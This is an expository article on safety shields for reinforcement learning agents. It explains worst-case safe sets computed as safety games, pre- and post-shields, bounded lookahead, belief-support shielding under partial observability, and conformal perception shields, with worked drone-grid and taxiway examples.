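# Worst-case safety rules in shields for learning agents

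## Learning agents, shields and safety rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. A shield is a separate component that checks the agent's actions against a safety rule and blocks or replaces those that fail. Engineers add shields because reinforcement learning does not guarantee that an agent will act safely, either while it learns or afterwards. Some shields use stricter rules than others. Under the strictest, the worst-case rule, a state is safe only if the agent can avoid every bad outcome whatever its environment does next.

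### Learning by trial and error

At every step, the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designers set high for results they want and low or negative for results they don't. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A new agent has no information about which actions earn high rewards, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It has to keep exploring even after it finds something that works, because something better may exist.

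The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

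*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building in 5B. If p is 0.95, the drone hits the building one time in twenty. Flying east from 4A is worse, since both possible outcomes are buildings.

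An agent with no experience of buildings has to fly into one before it can be penalized for doing so. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real crash would destroy the aircraft and perhaps kill someone below. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of university lecture notes by Alechina and Logan, presents a simulated case from Könighofer and colleagues in which a second drone actively tries to collide with the learning one. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions by first having them.

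Könighofer and colleagues group the responses to this problem into three kinds. Designers can shape the reward so that safe actions earn more, add a separate cost that the agent has to keep low, or block unsafe actions when the agent tries to take them. Blocking does not depend on what the agent has learned, but reward shaping and cost constraints both act through the learning process, so they are only as dependable as what the agent has learned so far. With either method, even a trained agent that always takes the best action it knows is not guaranteed to act safely.

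### Bad things that never happen

Shields usually enforce safety properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example "the drone never collides with an obstacle". A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example "the drone eventually delivers the package".

A finite stretch of flight can prove that a drone has violated a safety property, but not that it has violated a liveness property. A collision happens at a definite step and cannot be undone, whereas a drone that has not delivered after an hour may still deliver later. In Alechina and Logan's formal version, if an infinite run λ violates a safety property φ, then there is some step i such that every run with the same steps up to i also violates φ. Those steps are called a "bad prefix", and liveness properties have none. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety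 property. For example, "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a drone that has not arrived by then has already violated it.

Safety properties suit shields because there is always a moment before a violation when blocking an action could still help. However, an agent can have a perfect safety record without doing anything useful. For example, a drone that never takes off never collides with anything. The reward is still needed to train the drone to deliver packages.

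Some safety requirements span several time steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflow is G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

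The water level alone is not enough to determine whether the agent has broken the valve condition, because that depends on what happened in the last few seconds. The standard fix is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant past, and to include the automaton's current state in the overall state. Every safety requirement then becomes a rule that the agent must never enter a bad state, meaning one that itself violates the requirement.

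### Two places to put a shield

The idea of shields comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically generated component to a design too complex to verify in full, so that the two together would satisfy a few critical properties even where the design alone did not. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, which the AAAI conference published in 2018. The review by Könighofer and colleagues appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report few applications in reinforcement learning research so far, which they attribute to missing software and the expertise needed to write a suitable model.

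Before the agent chooses an action, a pre-shield takes the current state and returns the list of actions that pass the rule. The agent then picks from that list. For a car heading towards a cliff, the list would include braking and turning away but not driving straight on. The learning algorithm has to be able to accept such a list. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that take the forbidden actions as an extra input.

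A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment. It forwards the agent's chosen action unchanged if the action passes its check, and otherwise carries out a fallback action. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice of fallback to the user and suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action with the highest rating in the agent's learned estimates. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first one that passes. A post-shield works without changes to the agent, so engineers can add one to an already trained policy.

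When a shield replaces an agent's action during training, the designer must decide how to assign the reward. Suppose the agent chose to drive on, the shield braked, and the environment returned a reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting that reward to braking, the action actually taken. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the rejected choice. If the agent records a penalty for driving on, it tends to learn to avoid that action, though the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid it. If the agent instead records the same reward that braking earned, it has no reason to avoid driving on. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

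None of this affects how strict the shield is. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the pre-shield and the post-shield in the same way until the last step, where the pre-shield outputs a set of actions and the post-shield outputs a single action.

### What makes a shield rule-based

A shield is rule-based if its verdict comes from explicit conditions that people can read and test. The tank formula is one example. A simpler one is the traffic light that Bloem and colleagues use, at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield enforces these requirements with two conditions. The highway gets green if the controller asks for it and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets green if the controller asks for it, no emergency vehicle is coming, and the controller has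 not also asked for green on the highway. A truth table with eight rows covers both requirements, so an engineer can check every case by hand.

Most shields for learning agents also need a model that describes which states can follow from each state and action, with or without probabilities. The model can be much simpler than the world. Könighofer and colleagues note that the drone's model can leave out the temperature and even the destination, since neither is relevant to collisions. The shield's guarantee holds only relative to this model.

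The conditions can also be written as a short program. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) generate one for a quadcopter steered by a neural network. The program computes a reference command from the attitude angle η and the angular velocity ω, using a simple control formula, κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω, that the method has formally verified. If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ to the motors instead. With η at 0.1 and ω at 0.2, κ is about −0.31, so the shield would allow a command of 0.1 but replace a command of 0.5.

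An explicit rule can still be hard to read. Shi and colleagues compare their program with one produced by the earlier method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019). The earlier program predicts the next state, evaluates a fifteen-term polynomial on it, and switches to the fallback if the result is positive. A person can evaluate the polynomial and a computer can prove things about it, but few people would learn much by looking at it.

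Computed shields are often harder to inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical shield as a large lookup table of allowed actions for each state, with no indication of why an action is allowed. People can instead inspect the requirement, the model and the algorithm used to produce the table. Rieder and colleagues add small decision trees that explain the entries. In their example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. One tree shows that only braking is allowed below a distance of 5 metres. A further tree shows why: at constant speed the agent would next be at position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

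*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a "safety critic", a function that estimates from experience how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. The critic can be tested on examples, but unlike a written rule, it has no condition, such as "below 5 metres, brake", that someone could read and dispute. *FAITH* (2026), another filter of this type, accepts an action when its learned score is zero or less. The paper calls that score a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

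The boundary is not entirely sharp, because learning and proof can be combined. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a neural network that is trained to separate safe from unsafe states and then formally verified. A shield built on this network has a guarantee even though nobody can read the network. For a worst-case rule, the proof matters more than being able to read the network, and it seems fair to treat this as a borderline case.

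A legible rule can still be a bad one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) write the rule as a logic program, a list of facts and if-then clauses, with probabilities attached. If the sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, the program rates accelerating as safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. A traditional shield would allow only 1 or 0. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use a program of this type on a simulated city grid. It classes an action as unsafe if the next cell holds a pedestrian, and stopping as always safe.

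That rule is readable, so anyone can find its flaw by comparing it with one of the test maps. On that map, the environment makes the agent repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step, as if the agent had inertia. An agent moving towards a pedestrian may therefore hit the pedestrian even after choosing to stop, so looking one cell ahead is not enough. Ascari and colleagues also tested an agent that chose a whole stretch of road at a time and used a learned critic to estimate the safety of each stretch. On this map, it committed 98% fewer violations than the agent with the one-step rule when they trained the critic beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned along with the agent.

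A safety rule can account for later steps without becoming a learned score. The only figure in the tank requirement is 100 litres, but the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute from it prevents the agent from opening the valve once the level is above 93. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, and the outflow in that time may be zero, so 94 litres could become 100. Some water will probably leave the tank, and the inflow may be slower than the maximum, but the shield blocks the action because the model allows the worst case. Whether a shield may count a state as safe therefore depends on how far ahead it must check and which possibilities it must take into account.

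## What makes a state safe in the worst case

A state can meet every safety requirement and still make a later violation unavoidable. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, where it is safe if parked but unsafe if moving fast. Suppose that the road consists of cells and that the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If the car covered three cells in its last step, it will cover at least two in the next and at least one in the step after that, so it needs three free cells to stop. If only two free cells lie ahead, the car will crash whatever the agent does, even though it has not hit anything yet.

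The worst-case rule sorts states in advance by whether the agent can still avoid bad states from there. A shield that checked only whether the current state was bad would intervene too late.

### The largest set the agent can stay in

For every state s and action a, the shield's model gives a set T(s, a) of the states that can come next. The safe set is the largest set X of states that satisfies two conditions:

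1. No state in X is bad.
2. For every state s in X, there is at least one action a such that every state in T(s, a) is also in X.

Condition 2 looks circular because it uses X to define X, but any proposed X can be checked against it state by state. Many sets pass, including the empty set and, if a parked car can stay parked, the set of states in which the car is parked. If two sets pass, their union does too, because each state can keep using the action that worked in its original set. Combining all the sets that pass therefore gives a single largest one. A shield could keep the agent safe with a smaller set, but it would block more than it has to.

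Condition 2 requires a single action that works for every outcome the model allows. Reversing the order, so that each outcome only needs some action that would have worked, would make the condition much weaker. Suppose an agent has to leave a room through one of two doors, and the environment locks one of them after the agent has chosen. Whichever door the environment locks, the other is open, so the weaker condition holds. But neither door is open in every case, so condition 2 fails and the agent cannot be sure of getting out.

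The agent can still react to what happens instead of fixing a whole sequence of actions in advance, because condition 2 applies again in the next state, where the agent already knows what the environment did. Alshiekh and colleagues place the boundary between rounds differently, so that each round starts with the environment's move and the agent answers it. The agent still picks every action before it learns where that action leads.

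### Turning the wind into an opponent

Under the worst-case rule, T(s, a) is the set of next states to which the Markov decision process gives a probability above zero. The sizes of those probabilities don't matter, which leaves a two-player game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks the next state from T(s, a), and the agent wins if the play never reaches a bad state. Game theorists call this a safety game and the safe set the winning region.

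Modeling the wind as an opponent covers every possible sequence of gusts, including the most harmful one. Könighofer and colleagues add a practical reason for using an opponent: engineers may not have enough data to estimate the probabilities. Sometimes the opponent is real. For example, Pranger and Könighofer compute a shield of this kind for a simulated grid where an adversary tries to catch the agent.

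The delivery drone shows how the computation works. Könighofer and colleagues turn part of the grid into a game with only two of the drone's actions, north and east. The agent picks the direction, and either way the environment picks whether the wind diverts the drone to the northeast.

The algorithm works backwards from a list of the bad states. In each round, it adds every state in which each of the agent's actions could lead to a state already on the list. It stops when a round adds nothing. The states it added are dangerous, and those not on the list are safe.

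To run this by hand, let a building fill cells 5A to 5D, with open air above it and no other hazards nearby.

- **Round 1** adds 4A, 4B and 4C. In 4A, the wind can push both the north move and the east move into building cell 5B. The same holds one row up for 4B, with 5C, and for 4C, with 5D. Cell 4D stays off the list because a drone that flies north from there reaches 4E or 5E, both of which are clear of the roof.
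- **Round 2** adds 3A and 3B. From 3A, both moves can end in 4B, and from 3B, both can end in 4C. Neither cell is next to the building, but the wind can force the drone into a cell that is. Cell 3C stays off the list, since north leads to 3D or 4D.
- **Round 3** adds 2A, from which both moves can end in 3B.
- **Round 4** adds nothing. The only candidate left near the bottom row is 1A, and flying north from there leads to 1B or 2B, which are both safe.

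Könighofer and colleagues trace an unlucky flight from 2A. The drone chooses north each time, but the wind always diverts it northeast, through 3B and 4C and into the building.

The shield follows from the list. In 1A it allows north and blocks east, because flying east could put the drone in 2A. The collision would come three steps later, and only if the wind blew the wrong way every time.

Which states are safe depends on which actions the model includes. If the drone could also hover, and the wind could not move a hovering drone, every cell outside the building would be safe.

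### Stricter and weaker tests on the same grid

Suppose the wind diverts 5% of moves. For each cell west of the building, the table gives the round in which the algorithm adds the cell and the chance of a crash if the agent flies as safely as it can from there.

| Cell | Added in round | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 4A | 1 | 14.3% |
| 4B | 1 | 9.8% |
| 4C | 1 | 5% |
| 3A | 2 | 0.73% |
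| 3B | 2 | 0.25% |
| 2A | 3 | 0.0125% |
| The other ten cells in columns 1–4, rows A–D | never | 0 |

The "not bad now" rule accepts all sixteen cells, including 4A, where the drone has about a one-in-seven chance of crashing even if it does everything right. The "probably fine" rule, with a limit of 1%, accepts thirteen. The worst-case rule accepts ten. It rejects both 4A and 2A, even though a careful drone in 2A crashes only once in 8,000 attempts.

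That may seem excessive for a single flight, but less so for a drone that passes through 2A on every delivery, since the chance of at least one crash in 8,000 deliveries is about 63%. How much risk to tolerate is a separate decision, and the worst-case rule sets the threshold to zero.

An even stricter test would accept a state only if it is safe whatever the agent does. None of the sixteen cells would pass, because a drone that keeps flying east from any of them can hit the building. This is the right test for an agent without a shield, because nothing stops its bad choices. A shield blocks bad choices, so it is enough that the agent always has a good one.

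### How long the computation takes

Könighofer and colleagues give the running time as linear in the size of the game graph, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound, O(m), where m is the number of edges. A naive program would be slower because it would recheck every state in every round. The standard method avoids this by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe. When a state turns out to be dangerous, the program goes through the transitions that lead into it and crosses off the actions they belong to. A state whose count reaches zero is also dangerous. The program handles each transition only once, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions.

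The algorithm itself is efficient, and when the computation is slow, the cause is usually the size of the model. The game for the hot-water tank has only 602 states, while Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions. Each relevant feature multiplies the number of states. Cano and colleagues, for example, study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A shield can check a limit on jerk only if it remembers several past positions. The obvious method stores the last four, which gives 100 million combinations if there are 100 possible positions. Their improved method stores three, which gives one million, and they prove that no method can work with fewer in general.

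### Why the shield works and blocks no more than it must

The shield allows action a in state s exactly when every state in T(s, a) is in the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such shields have two properties, which they call correctness and minimum interference.

An agent that starts in the safe set never violates the safety rule, however long it runs. By condition 2, the shield allows at least one action in the starting state. Whichever allowed action the agent takes, and whatever the environment does next, the new state is also in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent therefore stays in the safe set, and by condition 1, no state in that set is bad.

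Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of correctness requires the shield to always leave the agent at least one action. Without this requirement, a shield that blocked every action would count as correct. The proof holds for any agent, including one that is untrained, badly trained or trying to crash, but it assumes that the agent starts in the safe set and that the environment only does what the model allows. No shield can guarantee safety from a dangerous starting state.

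To show minimum interference, suppose the shield blocks action a in state s. Then at least one state in T(s, a) lies outside the safe set, so it is bad or dangerous. If the environment moves there, it can force a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. Any shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue in terms of probability. For every blocked action, they construct an alternative environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every outcome the model allows has a positive probability. Taking the blocked action in that environment creates a risk of violation that no later behaviour can remove. The shield has to block the action because its observations can't rule this environment out.

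The shield is therefore minimal relative to its model but may still block actions that would have turned out fine in the real world, such as opening the tank's valve at 94 litres.

Minimum interference also holds for whole policies. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the two results: the shield makes every policy safe, and it leaves every policy that was already safe unchanged. A shield with the second property is called maximally permissive.

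One shield can provide both guarantees using only the current state, because policies that never violate the requirement can be combined state by state. If the agent follows one such policy in some states and another in the rest, every action still leads only to states in the safe set, so the combination is also safe. The shield therefore doesn't need to keep track of which policy the agent was following or what the agent would have done if random events had turned out differently. This no longer works once a shield allows some risk, because two acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then offer both guarantees in every model.

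### When zero probability means impossible

The worst-case rule drops the probabilities, but for safety requirements it accepts exactly the same states as a rule that demands a zero probability of violation.

If an agent stays safe with probability one, it also stays safe in the worst case, because any safety violation happens after a finite number of steps. The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the run is possible, these are all positive, so their product is too. Any possible violation therefore has a probability above zero. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument for agents that do not know which of several environments they are in.

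In a finite model, the agent cannot make the risk arbitrarily small either. From a dangerous state, the environment can force a violation within n steps, where n is the number of states that are not bad. If the least likely transition in the model has probability q, the chance of a violation is at least qⁿ, whatever the agent does. For the drone in 2A, three unlucky gusts are enough, so the chance is at least 0.05³, the one in 8,000 from the table.

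*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a team whose members choose their actions at random and independently, while an opponent moves at the same time. If the team can get its chance of staying safe arbitrarily close to 100%, it also has a strategy that makes it exactly 100%.

Worst-case safety depends only on which transitions are possible. If the wind diverted half of all moves, or one in a billion, the right-hand column of the table would change but the middle column would not. An engineer building the model needs to know every direction in which the wind can push the drone, but not how often it gusts. Leaving out a single transition can make a dangerous cell look safe.

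This works neatly only if the model has a finite number of states. If wind speed could take any value on a continuous scale, each exact value would have probability zero, yet one of them would occur.

### Why reaching a goal is different

The equivalence does not hold for liveness properties, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". Suppose an agent keeps tossing a fair coin and reaches its goal when the coin lands heads. The chance of n tails in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the agent reaches its goal with probability 1. But an endless sequence of tails is still possible. The agent can still succeed after any finite number of tails, so the argument from finite runs does not apply.

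If an opponent rather than chance decided how the coin landed, it would land tails every time and the agent would never reach its goal. Worst-case analysis is therefore a poor way to decide whether an agent will eventually succeed at a task that depends on luck.

Chatterjee and colleagues give a less artificial example with a deck missing one card. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as many times as they like, and then has to name the missing card. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have turned up, which takes about 230 draws on average, wins with probability 1. But the win is not certain, because one of the cards might never come up. If the deck instead contains one duplicate card, which the player has to name, no strategy wins with probability 1. The player can count which card appears most often, and counting for longer makes a mistake less likely but never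 rules it out.

An example from Brice and colleagues clearly shows the contrast between goals and safety. Two robots have to get past a guarded door. In each round, each robot either hides or tries to cross, and the guard scans one of them. The team succeeds if exactly one robot crosses while the guard is scanning the other. If both try to cross at once, they jam in the narrow doorway and break. The robots cannot coordinate their random choices. If each tries to cross with a probability of 1% per round, the team succeeds 99% of the time. Lowering that probability brings the team's chance of success closer to 100%, but never to 100%. If the robots only had to avoid breaking, they could guarantee it by hiding in every round.

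A worst-case shield can enforce a deadline only if the agent can meet it even with the worst luck the model allows. For example, "heads within 30 tosses" is a safety requirement that fails less than once in a billion attempts with a fair coin. Because failure is still possible, the worst-case rule classes the starting state as dangerous.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

The backward computation needs a model of every state in advance. Without one, a shield can simulate a limited number of steps forward from the current state and check those. This check does not guarantee safety beyond those steps.

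The two methods are closely related. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that after round k of the backward computation, the list contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a bad state within k steps. A state not yet on the list is safe for k steps, but a later round may add it. In a finite model the list eventually stops growing, because every round except the last adds at least one state. A long enough lookahead therefore gives the right answer, but nobody knows how long is enough without doing the full computation or understanding the particular problem very well.

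On the drone's grid, a shield must check at least three steps beyond each move. Suppose it allows a move if the drone will then be able to avoid the building for two more steps. In 1A, this shield allows the drone to fly east, because the wind cannot force a drone from 2A into the building within two steps. Once the drone is in 2A, both of its moves can take it to 3B, where the wind can force a crash in two steps. Neither move passes the check, so the shield's mistake was allowing the drone to fly east from 1A.

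Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a shield of this type for agents that play 1980s console games. The rules of these games are embedded in the program code, so the researchers had no model to work backwards through. Instead, they could use an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to try out moves before the agent made them. They compare their method to a rudimentary chess computer. In the road-crossing game Freeway, for example, the shield lets the character move up or down when the road is clear and blocks "up" when a car is too close.

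The games are deterministic apart from how they start, so there is no opponent to consider. The shield only has to find one sequence of moves that stays safe for a fixed number of steps, and it blocks any action after which no such sequence exists. The paper's introduction describes a stricter test, which requires every continuation to be safe, but its formal definition requires only one. The console has 18 possible actions, so looking five steps ahead takes up to 18⁵ sequences, or about 1.9 million. The search is usually much shorter because the shield first simulates what the agent would do anyway and tries alternatives only if that is unsafe.

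In the full version of the paper, the researchers tested seven agents on 43 safety properties, such as "don't lose a life" and "don't let the gun overheat". All seven agents violated 24 of them. The researchers then added a five-step shield to two of the agents and ran each from 30 starting positions. Without further training, both agents satisfied all of the "shallow" properties, meaning those where any violation results from something the agent did in the last ten frames. "Don't let the gun overheat" is shallow because the agent can always stop firing just in time.

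The shield did much less for properties that depend on earlier decisions. Of the 43 properties, 26 failed in every run for one agent and 21 for the other, with or without the shield. In the bowling game, a bad throw causes a miss hundreds of frames later, so a five-step shield would detect the problem only when the ball was about to pass the pins. Looking hundreds of frames ahead would solve this in theory, but the number of sequences to check grows exponentially with the number of steps.

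When the shield finds no safe sequence, it lets the agent take the action it had already chosen. Giacobbe and colleagues define "bounded safe" so that any behaviour in such a state counts, so an agent can satisfy the definition and then violate the safety property. This guarantee is much weaker than the name suggests, and it does not imply membership in the safe set.

Later researchers tried to extend the lookahead without simulating more steps. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game, simulates a limited number of steps in it, and uses safety critics to estimate what happens afterward. This lets the shield respond to more distant dangers, but its assessment of the later steps depends on a learned estimate. The paper bounds the probability that the shield predicts a violation correctly, whereas a worst-case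 shield would offer certainty.

A short lookahead can guarantee safety permanently if it ends in a state already known to be safe. A shield for a car could allow an action only if the car could still brake to a standstill within the simulated steps, whatever the environment did. If a parked car can stay parked indefinitely without harm, the parked states satisfy both conditions in the definition of the safe set. This method avoids computing the largest such set, but it makes the shield less permissive, because the shield also blocks actions after which the car could have driven on safely forever but could not have stopped within the simulated steps.

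## Judging many possible states at once

Every test so far starts from one exact state, such as a drone in cell 2A. Real agents often don't know their state that precisely. A robot's sensor readings may fit several positions, and a neural network that reads camera images may get the position wrong. Even with perfect sensors, a continuous speed can take infinitely many values, so no table can list a verdict for each.

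In all these cases, the shield works with a set of states B that should contain the true one, and it allows an action only if the action is safe in every state in B. In game terms, the environment now chooses both which state in B the agent is in and what happens next. Fewer actions are allowed as B grows.

### Hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives an observation, such as "wall to the north", instead of the state itself. The agent can keep track of how probable each state is, and researchers call that distribution its belief. A worst-case shield needs only the belief support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the new support is

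B′ = { s′ : s′ is in T(s, a) for some s in B, and s′ can produce z }.

In words, the shield collects every state that could follow from any member of B and then removes those that don't fit the observation.

Suppose a robot stands on a narrow platform of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a drop at each end. At every step it must jump two cells left or right. Only a right jump is safe from cells 1 and 2, and only a left jump is safe from cells 3 and 4. A robot that knows its cell can keep jumping safely forever, so all four cells are in the safe set. But if the robot knows only that it is in cell 2 or 3, it can't rule out a fall, because a right jump from 3 or a left jump from 2 would take it over the edge. The support {2, 3} is therefore dangerous even though both of its cells are safe, since no action is safe from both.

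The robot can survive without sensors or knowledge of its exact cell, as long as it knows which half it started in. A jump to the right takes it from {1, 2} to {3, 4}, and a jump to the left takes it back.

The shield has to run the backward computation on supports instead of single states, because an action that looks safe in every member of B can still lead to a support where no action is safe for all members. A support is bad if it contains a bad state, and dangerous if every action can lead to a bad or dangerous support. Suppose the platform is slippery and each jump covers either one or two cells. A robot with good sensors is still safe in all four cells. A robot without sensors is unsafe even if it knows that it starts in cell 1, because the only jump that looks safe takes it to 2 or 3, and no action is safe in both. A crude sensor that reports only "left half" or "right half" solves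 this problem, because it splits {2, 3} into {2} and {3}.

The price is the number of supports. Four states have 15 non-empty subsets, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1.

#### A shield compared with a state estimator

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that cannot see the full state. They require that the agent never enter a bad state and that it reach a goal with probability 1.

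Their shield rests on a proof that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing. As with visible states, the sizes of the probabilities therefore don't matter, and a partial model that lists only the possible transitions is enough. If the list matches reality exactly, the shield is valid for both parts of the requirement. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that never happen, provided it includes every one that can. Extra transitions give the imagined opponent more moves, which can make the shield stricter but not unsafe. They could undermine the goal part, though, because the shield might count on a route that doesn't exist. (The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper states the condition backwards, but the formal definition is right.)

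Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent would do as well with a state estimator as with a shield. The estimator gives the agent the current belief support as an extra input but blocks no actions. They used six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point. With the standard learning algorithm REINFORCE and 5,000 training episodes, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations per task during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with the shield committed none. Each episode can contain at most one violation, so the agents without a shield failed in well over half of their training episodes.

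The estimator sped up learning, though less than the shield did. It cannot make exploration safe because it summarizes the past and has no information about what the next action will do. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is harmless unless there is a gas leak. An estimator can show the agent that a leak is possible, but the agent would still have to cause an explosion to learn that switching on the light can trigger one.

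The shield and the estimator work well together. In the maze, a shielded agent without the estimator took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its position and prospects, while one with the estimator learned this quickly.

In another task, the agent has to get past a faster robot that it can see only at close range. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead, which shrank the support. But the shield barely improved the agent's rewards in this task, because most of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway.

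#### Planning with hidden states

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) used belief supports to shield an agent that plans while it acts. Their planner stores its belief as sample states called particles, simulates thousands of possible futures from them, and takes the action with the best average result.

In their example, a robot starts in the corner of a six-by-six grid and wants to move along the top row, where column 5 contains an obstacle. Each move covers one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move east, the robot may be in column 2 or 3. A second move east would end in column 3 or 4 if the robot is in column 2, but it could hit the obstacle in column 5 if the robot is in column 3. The shield therefore blocks the second move.

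On nine grid models, the planner without a shield entered between 0.5 and 192 unsafe states on average. With a shield, it entered none in the six models for which the computation finished. The computation exceeded the one-hour limit on the other three, one of which had only 1,081 states, far fewer than a shield can handle when the agent sees the state.

Sheng and colleagues got around this by dividing the grid into rooms, solving each room separately and joining the results. This version finished on all nine models, including one with 1.2 million states, but it can reject safe states. In one grid, the robot has to step back into the previous room to line itself up for a safe move forward, and the room-by-room computation does not find that route.

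The paper claims to prove a guarantee, but the planner in its experiments checks only particles, which are randomly sampled states. If a possible state is so rare that no particle represents it, the shield can allow an action that is unsafe there. This is unlikely with small grids and 10,000 particles per belief, but the worst-case rule is supposed to cover unlikely cases too.

### Perception that can be wrong

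Belief supports require a model of which observations each state can produce. For an aircraft that steers by camera, engineers would have to describe every image the camera might record from every position on the taxiway. Usually a neural network estimates the position instead, and its estimates are sometimes wrong.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the network's single estimate with a set of estimates. They get the set from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of the camera or of the network's errors. A common version works as follows:

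1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. Score each one by how badly the network did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true state.
3. Choose an error rate α and find a threshold that about a fraction 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. With n images, it is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

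With 825 images and α at 5%, the threshold is the 785th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but its sets are larger.

The conformal shield allows an action only if an ordinary shield, built for an agent with perfect perception, would allow it in every state in the set.

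#### The taxiway study

Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They put the robot in random positions and saved 5,500 camera images. They used 60% of these to train the network, 10% to validate it, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network sorts each image into one of five distances from the centreline and one of three headings, which makes 15 states. The robot can go straight, turn left or turn right, and it fails if it leaves the taxiway or rotates too far.

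The underlying shield uses a risk threshold instead of the worst-case rule. It allows an action if the agent could then keep its risk of failing within five steps to at most λ, which the researchers set to 10%, 20% or 30%. The worst-case rule would have been useless here because all 15 states are dangerous in the worst-case sense. In the published model, each command has a 5% chance of turning into each of the other two, and two accidental turns in the same direction are enough to make the robot fail from any starting state.

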